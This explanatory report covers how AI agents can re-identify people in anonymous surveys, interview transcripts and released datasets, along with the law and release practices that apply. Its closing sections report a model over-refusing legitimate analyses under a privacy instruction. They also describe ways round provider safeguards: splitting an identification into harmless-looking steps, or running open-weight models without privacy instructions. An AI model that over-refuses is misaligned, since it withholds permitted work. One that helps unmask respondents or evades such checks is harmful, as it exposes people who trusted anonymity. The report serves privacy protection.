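If 40 of the 5,000 members have ever sat on that committee, the remark applies to 0.8% of them. Multiplying 22.5 by 0.008 leaves an expected 0.18 others who fit, the same as with the original questionnaire, so one sentence has undone all the widening. Someone with the committee's membership lists would identify her correctly about 92% of the time. Committee members are probably older and more experienced than average, so the true chance is likely to be lower. If people with her four answers are three times as likely as other members to have served, an expected 0.54 others fit and the chance is about 77%.

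The comment alone leaves 40 candidates and the ticked boxes alone leave about 23. Only the combination points to her.

Respondents seldom protect themselves by refusing to answer. *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (2025) reports a survey of people who work in AI, in which only 39 of 796 declined to name their employer. The researchers interpreted this as trust in the survey's anonymity and added that staff of small start-ups would benefit from more reassurance. Reassurance would make those people feel safer, but it would not make them harder to identify, because the name of a ten-person company and a respondent's gender narrow the possibilities to a few people.

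### Interviewers that keep asking

An open survey question collects one comment, while an AI interviewer asks follow-up questions. The attack on the Anthropic interviews showed that a person's answers can together identify them even if no single answer does. Li told Northeastern University that people share information "gradually, not in one shot" and may not realize how much they have revealed.

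The arithmetic is the same as for demographic questions. Suppose the interviewer asks the member of the invented profession which software she uses, how she entered the profession, and what she is working on. One member in four uses the same software, one in five entered the same way, and one in ten would give the same answer about current work. Any one of these answers would leave, on average, at least two other people who also match her demographic answers. If the answers are independent, all three together would leave an average of 0.11 other people, and a match would be right about 95% of the time.

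In several experiments, AI interviewers got people to write more. Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, randomly assigned university students to a text chat with either a trained person or a small language model. The interviews covered times when the students had needed academic help, including times they hadn't asked for it. Across 41 interviews of similar duration, the AI asked more than twice as many questions and drew out about 65% more text. The researchers ran the model on their own computers, so no AI company received the transcripts, but the additional text could give someone more to search for when trying to identify a student.

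Larger studies had similar results. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Sepulvado, 2026) reports a web survey of 1,800 people in which chatbots that asked for elaboration got more detailed and informative answers but made the experience slightly worse for respondents. Ohio State University's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* reports a similar gain in a study of 2,243 American adults, using a chatbot that could ask up to three follow-up questions. None of these studies measured how many respondents became identifiable. Details about someone's job usually reveal a lot about who they are, but their reasons for opposing tariffs may not.

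### Whether people are franker with a machine

Some people also feel safer with an AI interviewer. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), 5 of 15 participants were more comfortable or more willing to share because they didn't feel observed or judged. One said the interview felt "more anonymous", although a transcript of an AI interview is no harder to trace than any other. Others gave shallower answers because they felt no obligation to a human listener.

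In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), 31 of 66 participants reported less pressure than they would feel with a human researcher, but the study had no comparison group interviewed by a person. *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) found that most respondents were at least as comfortable discussing finances and crime with an AI as with a human. Most of these respondents may have had no preference, since nobody in the first round and only six people in the second preferred the AI.

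Comfort is also weak evidence of honesty, because none of these studies could compare the answers with the truth. Guven and colleagues did find a difference in behavior, as all 22 skipped questions came from students talking to the AI. These students may have felt freer to refuse a machine, or they may have tired of its extra questions.

*Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns* (2026) studied employees at a consulting firm, which is closer to a setting where candor carries a risk. Employees rated several themes in a questionnaire and then discussed the same themes with an AI voice interviewer. In 20% to 41% of 44 sessions, depending on what counts as a good rating, an employee gave a theme a favorable score and later voiced a substantial concern about it. Employees still softened and limited their criticism in the interviews, and how much they did so depended on whether they saw the exercise as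 legitimate. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether a human interviewer would have heard more.

Cawley (2026), in *An exit interview is an expensive time to discover a management problem*, reports a claim that workers leaving a job would be more honest with an AI than with a human. If so, employers have a reason to use AI for exit interviews. Departing staff would then have a reason to be careful, because an exit interview can never be anonymous to an employer who knows who is leaving.

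### What the rules require

Under the Common Rule, information is identifiable if the investigator can "readily" tell whose it is, so the answer depends on who the investigator is. Staff comments might not count as identifiable for a university team with no access to the company's e-mail, even if the company itself could trace them in an afternoon. The rule governs research that US federal agencies fund or conduct, so it doesn't cover an employer's ordinary staff survey. It requires federal agencies to reconsider what counts as identifiable at least every four years, in consultation with experts on re-identification.

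Rothschild and colleagues conclude that people may still count as human subjects when researchers apply AI to data previously thought anonymous, because a model may re-identify them or infer things they never disclosed. If so, researchers keep all their duties toward these people.

AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) goes further than the Common Rule in one respect. It forbids members to disclose, without permission, anything that could identify participants, whether by itself or once someone combines it with other facts that are reasonably easy to get, and it explicitly counts identification by AI. On a plain reading, this covers giving a client its own employees' raw survey comments, since the client can compare them with the employees' e-mails. But the code binds only AAPOR's members, and many companies run their own surveys. Before the vote on the code, AAPOR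 (2026) told members that AI can increase the risk of identification even for de-identified data, and that it would replace the code's fixed five-year review cycle with more frequent reviews.

Consent forms do not yet address the risk that a respondent's own words will identify them. The Common Rule requires the forms to describe the extent, if any, to which researchers will keep identifying records confidential, so the forms can state the limits honestly. The template wording that many American universities use for online surveys promises confidentiality as far as the technology permits, and warns that a third party might intercept data sent over the internet. But the committee member's comment would identify her even if no one intercepted it.

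The advice in Rothschild and colleagues' report is more up to date. They suggest a brief line in the consent statement for routine uses of AI, such as transcription that a person checks. For an AI interviewer, they suggest a separate, clearly labeled section or consent item, with a chance to opt out where feasible. This advice mostly covers researchers' own use of AI, but respondents also need to know how other people might use AI on their answers.

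### The case for and against promising less

Li recommends that researchers at least tell participants how likely they are to be re-identified. The argument for dropping the word "anonymous" is that consent means little if it rests on a false belief, and that people who disclose an illness or criticize a manager cannot take their words back.

The opposing worry is that warnings could drive people away or make them guarded. If only people who don't fear being identified respond, the survey would misrepresent everyone else, and those with the most to complain about might be the first to stop responding. Rothschild and colleagues call survey research an industry built on trust, and note that public opinion of AI is already unfavorable.

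Experiments on confidentiality assurances have had mixed results. In the early 1990s, the survey methodologist Eleanor Singer and colleagues found that elaborate assurances could make people less willing to take part, apparently because they led people to expect intrusive questions. A 1995 review of such experiments by Singer and others found that assurances helped when the questions were sensitive and made little difference otherwise. These studies tested promises of protection, and nobody seems to have tested how people respond to a warning that AI might identify them.

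The old results suggest fitting the confidentiality statement to the survey. A poll on broadband speeds with five broad demographic questions doesn't need a paragraph on re-identification, and including one might do harm. A staff survey about harassment with an open comment box does need one, because there the assurance has the most effect on what people write, and breaking it does the most damage, both to the person who trusted it and to the next survey.

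### Practices that reduce the risk

Organizations can also make the promise truer by changing the survey.

| Practice | Risk it removes | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Ask less | Answers that nobody will analyze but that narrow the search | People with one very rare answer |
| Widen the bands | Matches on exact age, place or length of service | Unusual combinations |
| Store comments apart from demographics | Combining the two to single someone out | Comments that identify the writer alone |
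| Set a minimum group size | Reading one person's answer from a small group's result | Subtracting one report from another |
| State the limits | Respondents revealing details because they think nobody can trace them | People who don't read the notice |

Collecting less information is the easiest of these measures. SHRM notes that even surveys that promise anonymity ask for department, job title, salary level and years of service. In the invented profession, dropping subfield alone raises the average number of other people who fit from 0.18 to 1.8. The code of ESOMAR, an international market research association, has a separate article on data minimization. Researchers can likewise instruct an AI interviewer not to ask about names, places, dates or projects unless the study needs them.

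Separate storage works only if nothing links the two files, so the firm has to shuffle the rows and remove submission times and shared code numbers. Analysts can then no longer tell whether complaints about the early shift come mainly from women or from new staff. The firm can recover some of this information by counting the themes in each large group's comments before it separates the files.

A minimum group size should apply both to published groups and to the differences between them. In the department of 12, the firm could report either the whole department or the day shift, but not both. This rule doesn't protect comments, so a firm that withholds scores for teams of fewer than ten should not pass on those teams' comments word for word.

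Rewriting comments before managers see them removes some clues to who wrote them. In TechTarget's *Generative AI could make employee surveys truly anonymous*, a product manager at the survey company Qualtrics said he could probably recognize some of his own team by their writing, and that the company was testing AI rewrites to disguise it. But a faithful rewrite would still include identifying details, such as a mention of the standards committee.

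Respondents can also do some of the editing themselves, choosing what to remove. *Disclose with Care* (2026) reports an experiment with 188 people who talked to an interview chatbot. Participants shared more than they needed to, and those who could revise the transcript with an AI's help disclosed fewer personal details without lowering the quality of the data. Reviewing the transcript afterward suits this kind of interview better than a warning at the start, because nobody knows in advance what the follow-up questions will bring out.

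For a staff survey run by an outside firm, an honest notice might read:

> We will not ask for your name or try to find out who you are. Your employer will see scores only for groups of ten or more, and will see comments only after we have reworded them. Someone who knows you, or who uses AI tools, may still recognize you from what you write. We suggest leaving out any detail you would not want traced to you.

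The firm could keep all of these promises. The notice doesn't contain the word "anonymous", and the committee member can see from it which sentence to reconsider.

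## Rules and practices for releasing data

Universities, hospitals and statistical agencies often publish what people told them so that others can study it. Suppose a hospital interviews 60 patients about going back to work after heart surgery and wants to put the transcripts online. It deletes every name, date, place and phone number. One patient's transcript still contains this:

> I run a youth orchestra, and the operation fell three weeks before our first tour of Japan. My deputy conducted, and I watched the concerts on my phone.

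Whether privacy law still protects her transcript depends on where the hospital is and, in the United States, on which of two methods it uses.

### The European test

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, protects information about a person whom someone could identify by means "reasonably likely to be used". The phrase comes from Recital 26 in the law's preamble, which lists cost, time and available technology as factors in deciding which means qualify. If no such means exist, the information is anonymous and the GDPR does not apply to it.

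The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, explains how to apply the test in *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft that updates a 2014 opinion. The public could comment on the draft until October 30, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

The draft excludes ways of identifying someone that are impossible, illegal, or require a disproportionate amount of time, money and labor. Agents mostly reduce the labor. The EDPB expects them to make known techniques cheaper and to gather public information from many places faster. An agent could look for youth orchestras that had recently toured Japan for the first time and check who conducted. A determined journalist could have found the conductor without AI, so agents make more difference for patients whose clues are weaker and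 more scattered.

The EDPB also warns against assuming that data is safe because no one has a motive to identify the people in it. It reasons that motives are hard to prove and can change, and that people can identify someone by accident, for instance when an agent links records during an ordinary analysis.

A file passes the EDPB's check if it has no unique records, nobody can link a record to outside information about the same person, and nobody can infer anything specific and meaningful about an individual. A file that fails one of these tests may still be anonymous on closer analysis. Any long transcript is unique, so an interview's anonymity usually depends on whether someone can link it to outside information. The conductor's transcript fails the linking test if the orchestra's website mentions the tour and her absence.

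An attack makes data personal only if its results are reliable enough to single someone out. In the EDPB's example, an attacker who estimates the salaries of a whole workforce and gets one right, but cannot tell which, does not make the data personal. A model's ability to distinguish its good guesses from its bad ones therefore matters legally as well as practically. The strongest set-ups in Wen and Li's tests showed this ability.

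The EDPB considers a dataset anonymous only if the likelihood of identification is insignificant for everyone in it. If a hospital releases a file of 60 patient transcripts, one identifiable patient can therefore make the whole file personal data, unless the hospital handles that patient's record separately. Wen and Li matched 43 of the 1,250 Anthropic interviews, or 3.44%. If each of the 60 transcripts carried the same risk independently, the chance that none was identifiable would be 0.9656^60, or about 12%. To raise that chance to 95%, the hospital would have to reduce the risk per transcript to below about one in 1,200.

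### Who has to be able to identify the person

The same transcript can be personal data for one organization and anonymous for another. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, confirmed this in September 2025 in EDPS v SRB, a case about written comments. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on its preliminary decision about compensation. It pseudonymized some of the comments and sent them to the consulting firm Deloitte. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, that the SRB had not told them it would share their data with Deloitte.

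*Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the EU, reports that a personal opinion is necessarily linked to the person who holds it. The European Data Protection Supervisor therefore did not have to examine the comments to establish that they related to the people who wrote them. The Court also held that pseudonymous data are not personal data for everyone, because a recipient may have no way of identifying anyone. But the Single Resolution Board still had to tell commenters who would receive their comments, regardless of whether Deloitte could identify them. That duty applies when an organization collects the data and depends on whether that organization can identify the person. The official notice, *Case C-413/23 P* (2025), records that the Court set aside the lower court's judgment and sent the case back.

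Under this ruling, the conductor's transcript is personal data for the hospital, which knows who she is. It might be anonymous for a university that received it without her name, but only if the university could not reasonably identify her. A web search might be enough to identify her. In either case, the hospital would have to tell her that the university receives the transcript. The ruling leaves less room for sharing free text than for sharing coded numbers, since a reader may recognize the writer without the list of names.

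EU lawmakers may change the definition of personal data. The Digital Omnibus, proposed by the European Commission in November 2025, would amend the GDPR and several other laws (Rijo 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The Commission wanted the GDPR to state that information is not personal for an organization that cannot itself identify the person, even if a later recipient could. Under the EDPB's draft, however, if an organization is reasonably likely to pass a file to someone who can identify people in it, the file is personal data for that organization too.

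The member states' governments agreed on their position in October 2026, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). They want to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymization, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. They still had to negotiate a final text with the Parliament and the Commission, and the current test applies until the EU adopts one.

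### The American health rules

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, covers hospitals, doctors, insurers and their contractors, so it does not apply to most surveys. A hospital may release records without patients' permission once it has de-identified them by one of two methods.

Under the Safe Harbor method, the hospital removes 18 listed kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, record numbers, web addresses, dates more exact than a year, and most places smaller than a state. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. The conductor's transcript contains none of the specific items, but a strict reader might count the tour of Japan under the list's final catch-all, which covers any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code.

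The US health department's 2012 guidance gives the occupation "current President of State University" in a patient's record as an example of such a characteristic. Under the same guidance, though, knowing about studies of re-identification methods does not in itself amount to actual knowledge. A hospital that knows about the experiments with language models could therefore still publish its transcripts under Safe Harbor, provided it had not noticed that a particular patient stood out.

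The alternative is expert determination, in which someone with suitable statistical training must conclude, and document, that there is only a very small risk that an expected recipient could identify anyone using the file and other reasonably available information. This method can account for language models. If the hospital puts its file online, the expected recipients include anyone with an agent, so the expert could run one on the transcripts and insist on changes if it identified the conductor. But the rule doesn't require such a test or set a numerical limit for "very small", so an expert who only counted how many patients shared an age and a region might approve the same file.

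According to the 2012 guidance, some experts approve a release for a limited time because technology and the available information change. This works when the hospital can take the data back afterward.

### A file cannot be recalled

A hospital that gives too many employees access to its records can withdraw that access, but it cannot recall a file that strangers have copied. AOL took its users' search histories offline within days of publishing them in 2006, yet Ko and colleagues could still run agents on them twenty years later. Attackers can therefore try each new model on data whose protection was fixed at release.

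Wen and Li's results give a rough idea of how quickly attackers improve. On the same 143 synthetic interviews, GPT-4.1 Mini with web search named 60 people (42%), and GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning setting named 136 (95%). OpenAI released the two models about 15 months apart, in April 2025 and July 2026. Some of the difference comes from size and effort, because GPT-4.1 Mini is a small model that answers without a separate reasoning stage.

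GPT-5 Mini, a small model released in August 2025, is a fairer comparison. With minimal reasoning, it named 61.5% of the interviewees in the 143 interviews, about 20 percentage points more than GPT-4.1 Mini, released four months earlier. With high reasoning, it named 84.6% of them. All these figures are inflated because the set includes only interviews that at least one model had already solved.

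Lin and Slavković describe privacy risk in the AI era as "temporal, adaptive, and cumulative". It is cumulative because each further use or release can add to what an attacker knows. Under the EDPB's draft, anonymous data become personal data again if the risk of identification is no longer insignificant, and whoever controls their use is accountable. A university that downloaded the hospital's file in good faith could become accountable in this way. The EDPB calls it good practice to reassess the risk periodically, but does not expect organizations to repeat assessments they made under the 2014 opinion.

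### Ways of giving access

Publishing a file is only one of several ways to let others use it.

| Choice | What it prevents | What can still go wrong | Cost to research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open file | Only what editing prevents | Anyone can attack it, with any later model | Details lost in editing |
| Licensed access | Searches by casual strangers | A licensee breaks the terms or loses the file | Applications, delays and refusals |
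| Secure room | Copying the file or giving it to an outside agent | A researcher remembers a telling detail, or a result reveals someone | Slow work, checks on every result, few AI tools |
| Queries with differential privacy | Learning much about one person, if ε is small | Little protection if ε is large | No reading of the text, and noisy results for small groups |
| Synthetic data | Matching real records, if the generator copied none | The generator reproduces someone's details | Findings may not hold for real people |
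| No release | Attacks by outsiders | Theft or misuse within the organization | Nobody else can check or reuse the data |

A license forbids identification but does not make it harder. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) does not treat a contract as equivalent to a legal prohibition, and says contractual terms should only supplement technical protection. *Anonymous in Name Only* (2026) makes a similar argument about the search data that Google must share with competitors under the EU's Digital Markets Act. It reports that people can still be re-identified after the European Commission's anonymization measures, possibly in large numbers, and concludes that contracts cannot make up for weak protection of the data or stop leaks and malicious insiders. Unlike an open release, a license does give the organization releasing the data a list of who holds the file and someone to sue.

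In a secure room, researchers work on computers they cannot copy files from, and staff check each result before it leaves. This stops someone from running a web-searching agent on the whole file. Secure rooms suit tables better than interviews, because a researcher can remember details from an interview, such as a youth orchestra and a tour of Japan, and search for them at home.

Data can also get out through AI models. The EDPB's draft treats a trained model as a condensed form of its training data, from which someone might extract facts about a person by prompting. A researcher who trained a model on the transcripts and took it home could therefore be taking patients' details too. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) argues that re-identification tests under the guidelines need their own technical validation.

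Query-only access lets a researcher ask for counts and get noisy answers. If the hospital allows 20 questions and a total ε of 2, or 0.1 per question, the usual method adds noise with a standard deviation of √2/0.1, or about 14. If 25 of the 60 patients had gone back to work within three months, the answer might easily be 11 or 39. The same noise would hardly matter with 10,000 patients, but for a small interview study this method leaves very little useful information.

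Synthetic data protect people only if the program that generates the data does not pass on details about individuals. Models could name many of the people behind Wen and Li's synthetic interviews because the researchers deliberately built each interview from facts about a real person. Lin and Slavković warn that synthetic data can reproduce some patterns but distort the quantity a researcher wants to estimate. They list exploration, teaching and software development among the possible uses.

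The hospital would probably do best to license the transcripts to named researchers after cutting the passage about the tour. The cut would remove the story of a conductor who missed her concerts, but keep most of what she said about returning to work.

### The dispute over the 2020 census

The best-known argument over whether such protection is worth its drawbacks concerns the US census. Census tables give counts for small areas, and enough of these counts can reveal the individual records behind them. In an invented block with three residents, the tables might show that the residents are aged 8, 36 and 70, that only one is male, that no woman is over 65, and that the only Asian resident is an adult woman. The 70-year-old must then be the man, the 36-year-old the Asian woman, and the 8-year-old a girl.

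The Census Bureau used its 2010 tables to reconstruct a record for each of the 309 million residents. It reported in 2019 that 46% of these records exactly matched a real person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. For the 2020 census, it adopted differential privacy, adding noise to nearly all population counts below the state level.

In 2022 the demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper objected that the Bureau had not measured how many matches would occur by chance. They simulated residents with random ages and sexes and gave each one the block's most common race and ethnicity. They calculated that about 41% of these simulated residents would match a real one. By the formula used earlier for attribute inference, the Bureau's reconstruction improved on this baseline by only (0.46 − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41), or about 8%. They concluded that the experiment had not shown a credible threat.

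John Abowd and colleagues at the Bureau replied in 2023 by looking at people for whom the most common answer is wrong. They found that in 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people, an attacker could verify from the published tables alone that the reconstruction was perfect, with ages grouped into bands. In those blocks, they could infer the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million people who were unique in their block and differed from the majority, with 95% accuracy. Guessing the majority's answer would always fail for these people, so chance cannot explain the result.

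The reply answers the objection for people who differ from their neighbors, but it does not justify the 46% figure, because chance could produce most of it. How much harm follows is still open to dispute. To learn a person's recorded race and ethnicity, an attacker must already know her address, age and sex.

For the 2020 tables used to draw voting districts, the Bureau set ε at 17.14 for data on people. By the definition of differential privacy, one person's answers could then change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e^17.14, or about 28 million, so the formal guarantee is weak. Because the Bureau divided that total among many tables, the smallest areas still have enough noise that it advises users to combine blocks. This noise made the data less accurate for researchers who study small places.

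Lin and Slavković expect AI to automate this kind of reconstruction. If it does, other publishers of detailed tables will face the same choice with far less expertise than the Census Bureau has.

### Testing a file before release

Publishers can try to de-anonymize their own files before releasing them. A hospital releasing patient transcripts, for example, knows who its patients are, so it can check every name an agent proposes, which the researchers who attacked the Anthropic interviews could not do. It could run several agents with web search more than once on each edited transcript and record correct names, wrong names and refusals. A refusal doesn't show that a transcript is safe, because another model might answer. The hospital would then edit or withhold any transcript that an agent had solved and test the file again, since other clues may remain after the first edit. The searches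 send clues to outside companies, so the hospital should settle beforehand what those companies may keep.

If an agent names the conductor, the hospital knows that the file is unsafe, but if no agent names anyone, it knows only that those agents failed on that day. The hospital can add a safety margin, as the EDPB recommends, by giving the agent an advantage that real attackers lack today, such as the list of all 60 patients. It can also check that the test works by including a few transcripts from volunteers who are known to be easy to identify. If the agent misses them, its failure to identify anyone else is weak evidence that the file is safe.

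A publisher with a huge file may be able to test only a sample. If none of *n* randomly chosen records is identified, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/*n*. For example, if a publisher tests 300 of a million chat logs and identifies none, about 10,000 of the million could still be identifiable. Lowering that limit to 100 would take about 30,000 tests with no identifications. Li's searches for the Anthropic interviewees cost under fifty cents each, and at that price the tests would cost less than $15,000, a small sum for a large release.

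Thees and colleagues urge statisticians to include AI agents in their models of attackers and to prefer methods with formal guarantees over methods that rely on the assumption that identifying people takes too much work.

The sdcMicro package, a free tool for protecting tables in the statistical language R, now has two functions that use a language model. One suggests which columns are quasi-identifiers. The other suggests ways to merge categories or add noise, tries each on a copy of the data, and blanks out cells until the table satisfies *k*-anonymity. It scores each version by how much information was lost, has the model revise its suggestions, and offers the user the best version. The model receives column names, category labels and summary counts, but never the records.

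In the package's example, which has 4,580 records and seven quasi-identifiers, the program blanked out less than 1% of the cells to make every combination of values appear in at least three records. But the model's list of quasi-identifiers included roof and wall materials and left out age. The guide shows how to add age by hand. Without that correction, the result does not protect people from an attacker who knows their age. According to the guide, the suggestions are a starting point, and the functions do not yet ensure variety in sensitive values within a group. They also do not protect free text, such as the hospital's transcripts.

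### Published chatbot logs

Researchers have published large collections of conversations with chatbots. WildChat, released in 2024, contains a million conversations with ChatGPT from people who agreed to publication in return for free access. The researchers masked names and similar details but kept a scrambled version of each user's IP address. Like the code numbers in AOL's search histories, the scrambled address can link one person's conversations, so a reader may be able to connect a request to improve a cover letter with a question about an illness.

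Xin and colleagues ran the same attack on WildChat, a set of chatbot conversations, as on their medical descriptions. The attacker found the right conversation 97% of the time in the original text and 82% after Microsoft's redaction service had processed it. The researchers also generated artificial conversations from the real ones. An attacker could learn only 17% of the original information from these, but their mix of topics was much less accurate, scoring 0.63 against 0.92 for the real conversations. Adding differential privacy at ε = 64 lowered the score to 0.06, where zero means no better than assuming that every topic is equally common.

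Wen and Li chose not to publish their synthetic interviews or the names behind them, to prevent misuse. The interviews also attribute invented answers to real people. Thees and colleagues likewise withheld their simulated location traces, although the participants had consented to the experiment, because the traces might still identify them. These decisions make it harder for other researchers to check the results. Wen and Li are designing a hosted service with controlled access, so researchers could use the interviews for evaluation without receiving a copy.

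## Safeguards against misuse

A hospital can choose what data to publish, but not which tools people later use on it. The companies that run language models have some control over how their models are used. They can ban identifying people from anonymous data in their terms of use, train models to refuse, use filters to block requests or answers, and suspend accounts. They can also test how well a new model identifies people before releasing it. Researchers have measured how often models refuse and how well they follow privacy instructions, but nobody seems to have published figures on how often account monitoring catches someone trying to identify a writer.

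### What the terms of use forbid

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers to "identify, unmask, or locate people from anonymous or pseudonymous activity" in order to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them. Another clause bans tracking a person's online activities or communications without consent. The current version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms.

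Whether the ban on unmasking applies depends on the user's purpose. A manager who pastes in the tram commuter's comment to find out who has been complaining would probably break it, but a survey firm checking whether the same comment is safe to publish would not. Both might type the same question, so a model that receives only the comment and the question cannot tell them apart. Anthropic also allows journalism, content moderation and authorized security research, as long as they do not serve a banned purpose.

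Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* bans content that "tracks or monitors people without their consent" and the use of personal data without legally required consent. Identifying the writer of one anonymous comment might break the second rule in a country with a strict privacy law, though it is not clearly tracking.

The help page for Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes automated systems and human reviewers who look for misuse, including attempts to generate content that violates someone's privacy. Anthropic also monitors how people use its products and may warn customers, slow or limit their access, or close their accounts. It may agree to different restrictions with some government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. That exception matters because Lermen and colleagues list governments that want to unmask dissidents and journalists among the likely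 attackers.

### How often models refuse

Desai and colleagues asked five models to identify who wrote each of thousands of texts. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 refused most often, but on fewer than 2% of the texts, including requests that Anthropic's filters blocked. The filters blocked Fable 5.2 on 20 journal reviews, 3 Reddit comments and 1 paper. The number of blocked reviews is odd because the reviewers had signed them. The filters may have reacted to the reviews' scientific subject matter, since Anthropic has special filters for areas such as the life sciences.

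Sometimes a model analyzed the text and then answered that the author was anonymous. Fable 5.2 did this 151 times, usually because it found too little evidence. Only 50 of its 162 written refusals and answers of this kind mentioned privacy or the danger of naming the wrong person.

The refusal rate also depended on how the request reached the model. Through the API, the interface that lets programs send text to a company's model, Fable 5.2 gave no answer on 14 of 1,258 Reddit comments, or about 1%. Through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming application, it gave no answer on 323, or 26%. Desai and colleagues don't establish why. Applications usually add their own instructions to each request, which may explain the difference. If so, a company could make a model refuse more often without retraining it. But the model still answered on about three-quarters of the comments in Claude Code, and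 an attacker could use the API instead.

Ko and colleagues gave models pairs of small tables, one anonymous and one of known individuals, and counted refusals. No model refused when the request looked like an ordinary analysis, though the models often matched the person anyway. They rarely refused explicit requests for a match. GPT-5 refused most often, on 5 of 20 tasks, when the user named a target and the clues were places and times. It refused none when the clues were the same but the user named nobody. Ko and colleagues suggest that naming a target and giving locations resembles tracking, which safety training discourages more strongly than comparing shopping habits. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may refuse more or less often.

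### Telling a model not to identify anyone

Developers can give an agent standing instructions that apply to every request. Wen and Li used such an instruction to forbid re-identification, then asked the models to identify the people behind 143 of their synthetic interviews. On average, the share of people named correctly fell from 75.1% to 21.6%, a larger drop than they achieved with any method of editing the text. The table shows eight of the twelve set-ups.

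| Set-up | No privacy instruction | With privacy instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, highest reasoning | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.5% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.2% | 2.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.2% | 7.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high reasoning | 84.6% | 11.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 42.7% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97.2% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini, minimal reasoning | 61.5% | 58.0% |

The average combines models that mostly obeyed the instruction with models that mostly didn't. The last three in the table and GPT-4.1 Mini with search produced three-quarters of the remaining correct names. Three of those four do little or no reasoning before they answer. GPT-5 Mini obeyed far more often when it reasoned at length, perhaps because longer reasoning let it detect the conflict between the request and the instruction.

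Withholding the name did not always protect the person. The models gave no name in 989 of the 1,716 answers. In 58% of the 989, they still described the person with details that a reader could search for, such as occupation, institution and field of research. In 37% of the 989, the name had already appeared in the model's search results. GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest setting and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored zero, but Terra's searches found the person in 18% of the interviews and Gemini's in 62%. Anyone who can read an agent's search log can therefore see some of the names. In one case, a model put the person's real name into its searches, which sent it to the search company. Wen and Li conclude that testers should check what an agent finds as well as what it answers.

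The instruction also doesn't protect people from someone who sets up an agent to identify them, because that person will leave it out. An employer could still add it to the agent its analysts use, so that nobody matches survey comments to staff by accident.

### The cost to ordinary work

Ko and colleagues also tested a privacy instruction telling agents not to match records between the two tables, to refuse requests to identify a person, and to offer group statistics instead. They counted how often an agent linked the right records and scored, from 0 to 1, how well it completed the user's task.

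| Request | Model | Right records linked, before and after | Task score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary analysis | Claude 4.5 | 77%, 7% | 0.97, 0.92 |
| An ordinary analysis | GPT-5 | 13%, 0% | 0.87, 0.77 |
| Find anyone in both tables | Claude 4.5 | 92%, 7% | 0.98, 0.82 |
| Find anyone in both tables | GPT-5 | 85%, 0% | 0.85, 0.79 |
| Find a specified person | Claude 4.5 | 98%, 3% | 0.99, 0.45 |
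| Find a specified person | GPT-5 | 85%, 2% | 0.87, 0.82 |

The instruction stopped nearly all of the matching. The largest drop in score, Claude 4.5's from 0.99 to 0.45, came when the user had asked for a particular person, so part of it is the instruction working as intended. But GPT-5 stopped matching almost as completely and its score fell by only 0.05, which suggests that Claude 4.5 also refused work it could have done safely. The ordinary analyses better show how much the instruction reduces the models' usefulness, because the user had asked for nothing improper in them. Both models did somewhat worse on those too.

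Some people have good reasons to ask for a match. In one test scenario, a company wants to know whether its anonymous product reviewers ever bought anything, which is a normal way to look for fake reviews. Anthropic permits tracking that people have agreed to, such as fraud checks on a bank account, but an anonymous reviewer may not have agreed to any. The policy is open to interpretation in a case like this, and a model has to decide in seconds.

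Refusing every de-anonymization request would also obstruct people trying to protect anonymity. A hospital that wants to test its transcripts before release needs an agent that tries hard to name the patients. If the strongest models refuse, the hospital must test with weaker ones and may publish a file from which an attacker with a better model can identify patients. Anthropic already lets cybersecurity and life sciences researchers apply for looser filters, and it could do the same for organizations testing their own data. The hospital knows who its patients are, so the agent would only need to report whether it had found the right person and which passages revealed the patient's identity.

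Refusing every request to identify an author would also take a tool away from historians. Asking who wrote an unsigned pamphlet from the 1780s endangers nobody, and Mosteller and Wallace's work on the Federalist papers addressed the same kind of question. Models could still help with most such scholarship if they refused only requests about recent writing by private people, although a model can't always tell how old a text is.

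### Whether safeguards can stop an attacker

Lermen and colleagues doubt that providers can block these attacks, because an attacker can split an identification into steps that each look harmless. They add that monitoring and better refusals might still help. Even without splitting up the task, they got an agent to propose names for a third of the Anthropic scientists they tried to identify.

Desai and colleagues are more hopeful. They cite Claude Code's higher refusal rate as proof that companies can already make their models refuse more often, and they told Anthropic and OpenAI about their results before publishing. The two teams consider different attackers. For Desai and colleagues, it is someone who pastes in one text and asks who wrote it, and a refusal can stop that person. Lermen and colleagues built a program that processes thousands of accounts. No single request has to look suspicious,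 so a company would have to notice the pattern across many requests.

Safeguards are harder to enforce on models that anyone can download, and the best of these identified Wen and Li's interviewees about as often as the leading companies' models did. Someone who runs one privately has no account for a company to suspend. Kimi K3, one of these models, mostly obeyed the privacy instruction, but whoever runs it can leave the instruction out. Refusals by the leading companies therefore do little to stop an attacker who can search the web and has some technical skill.

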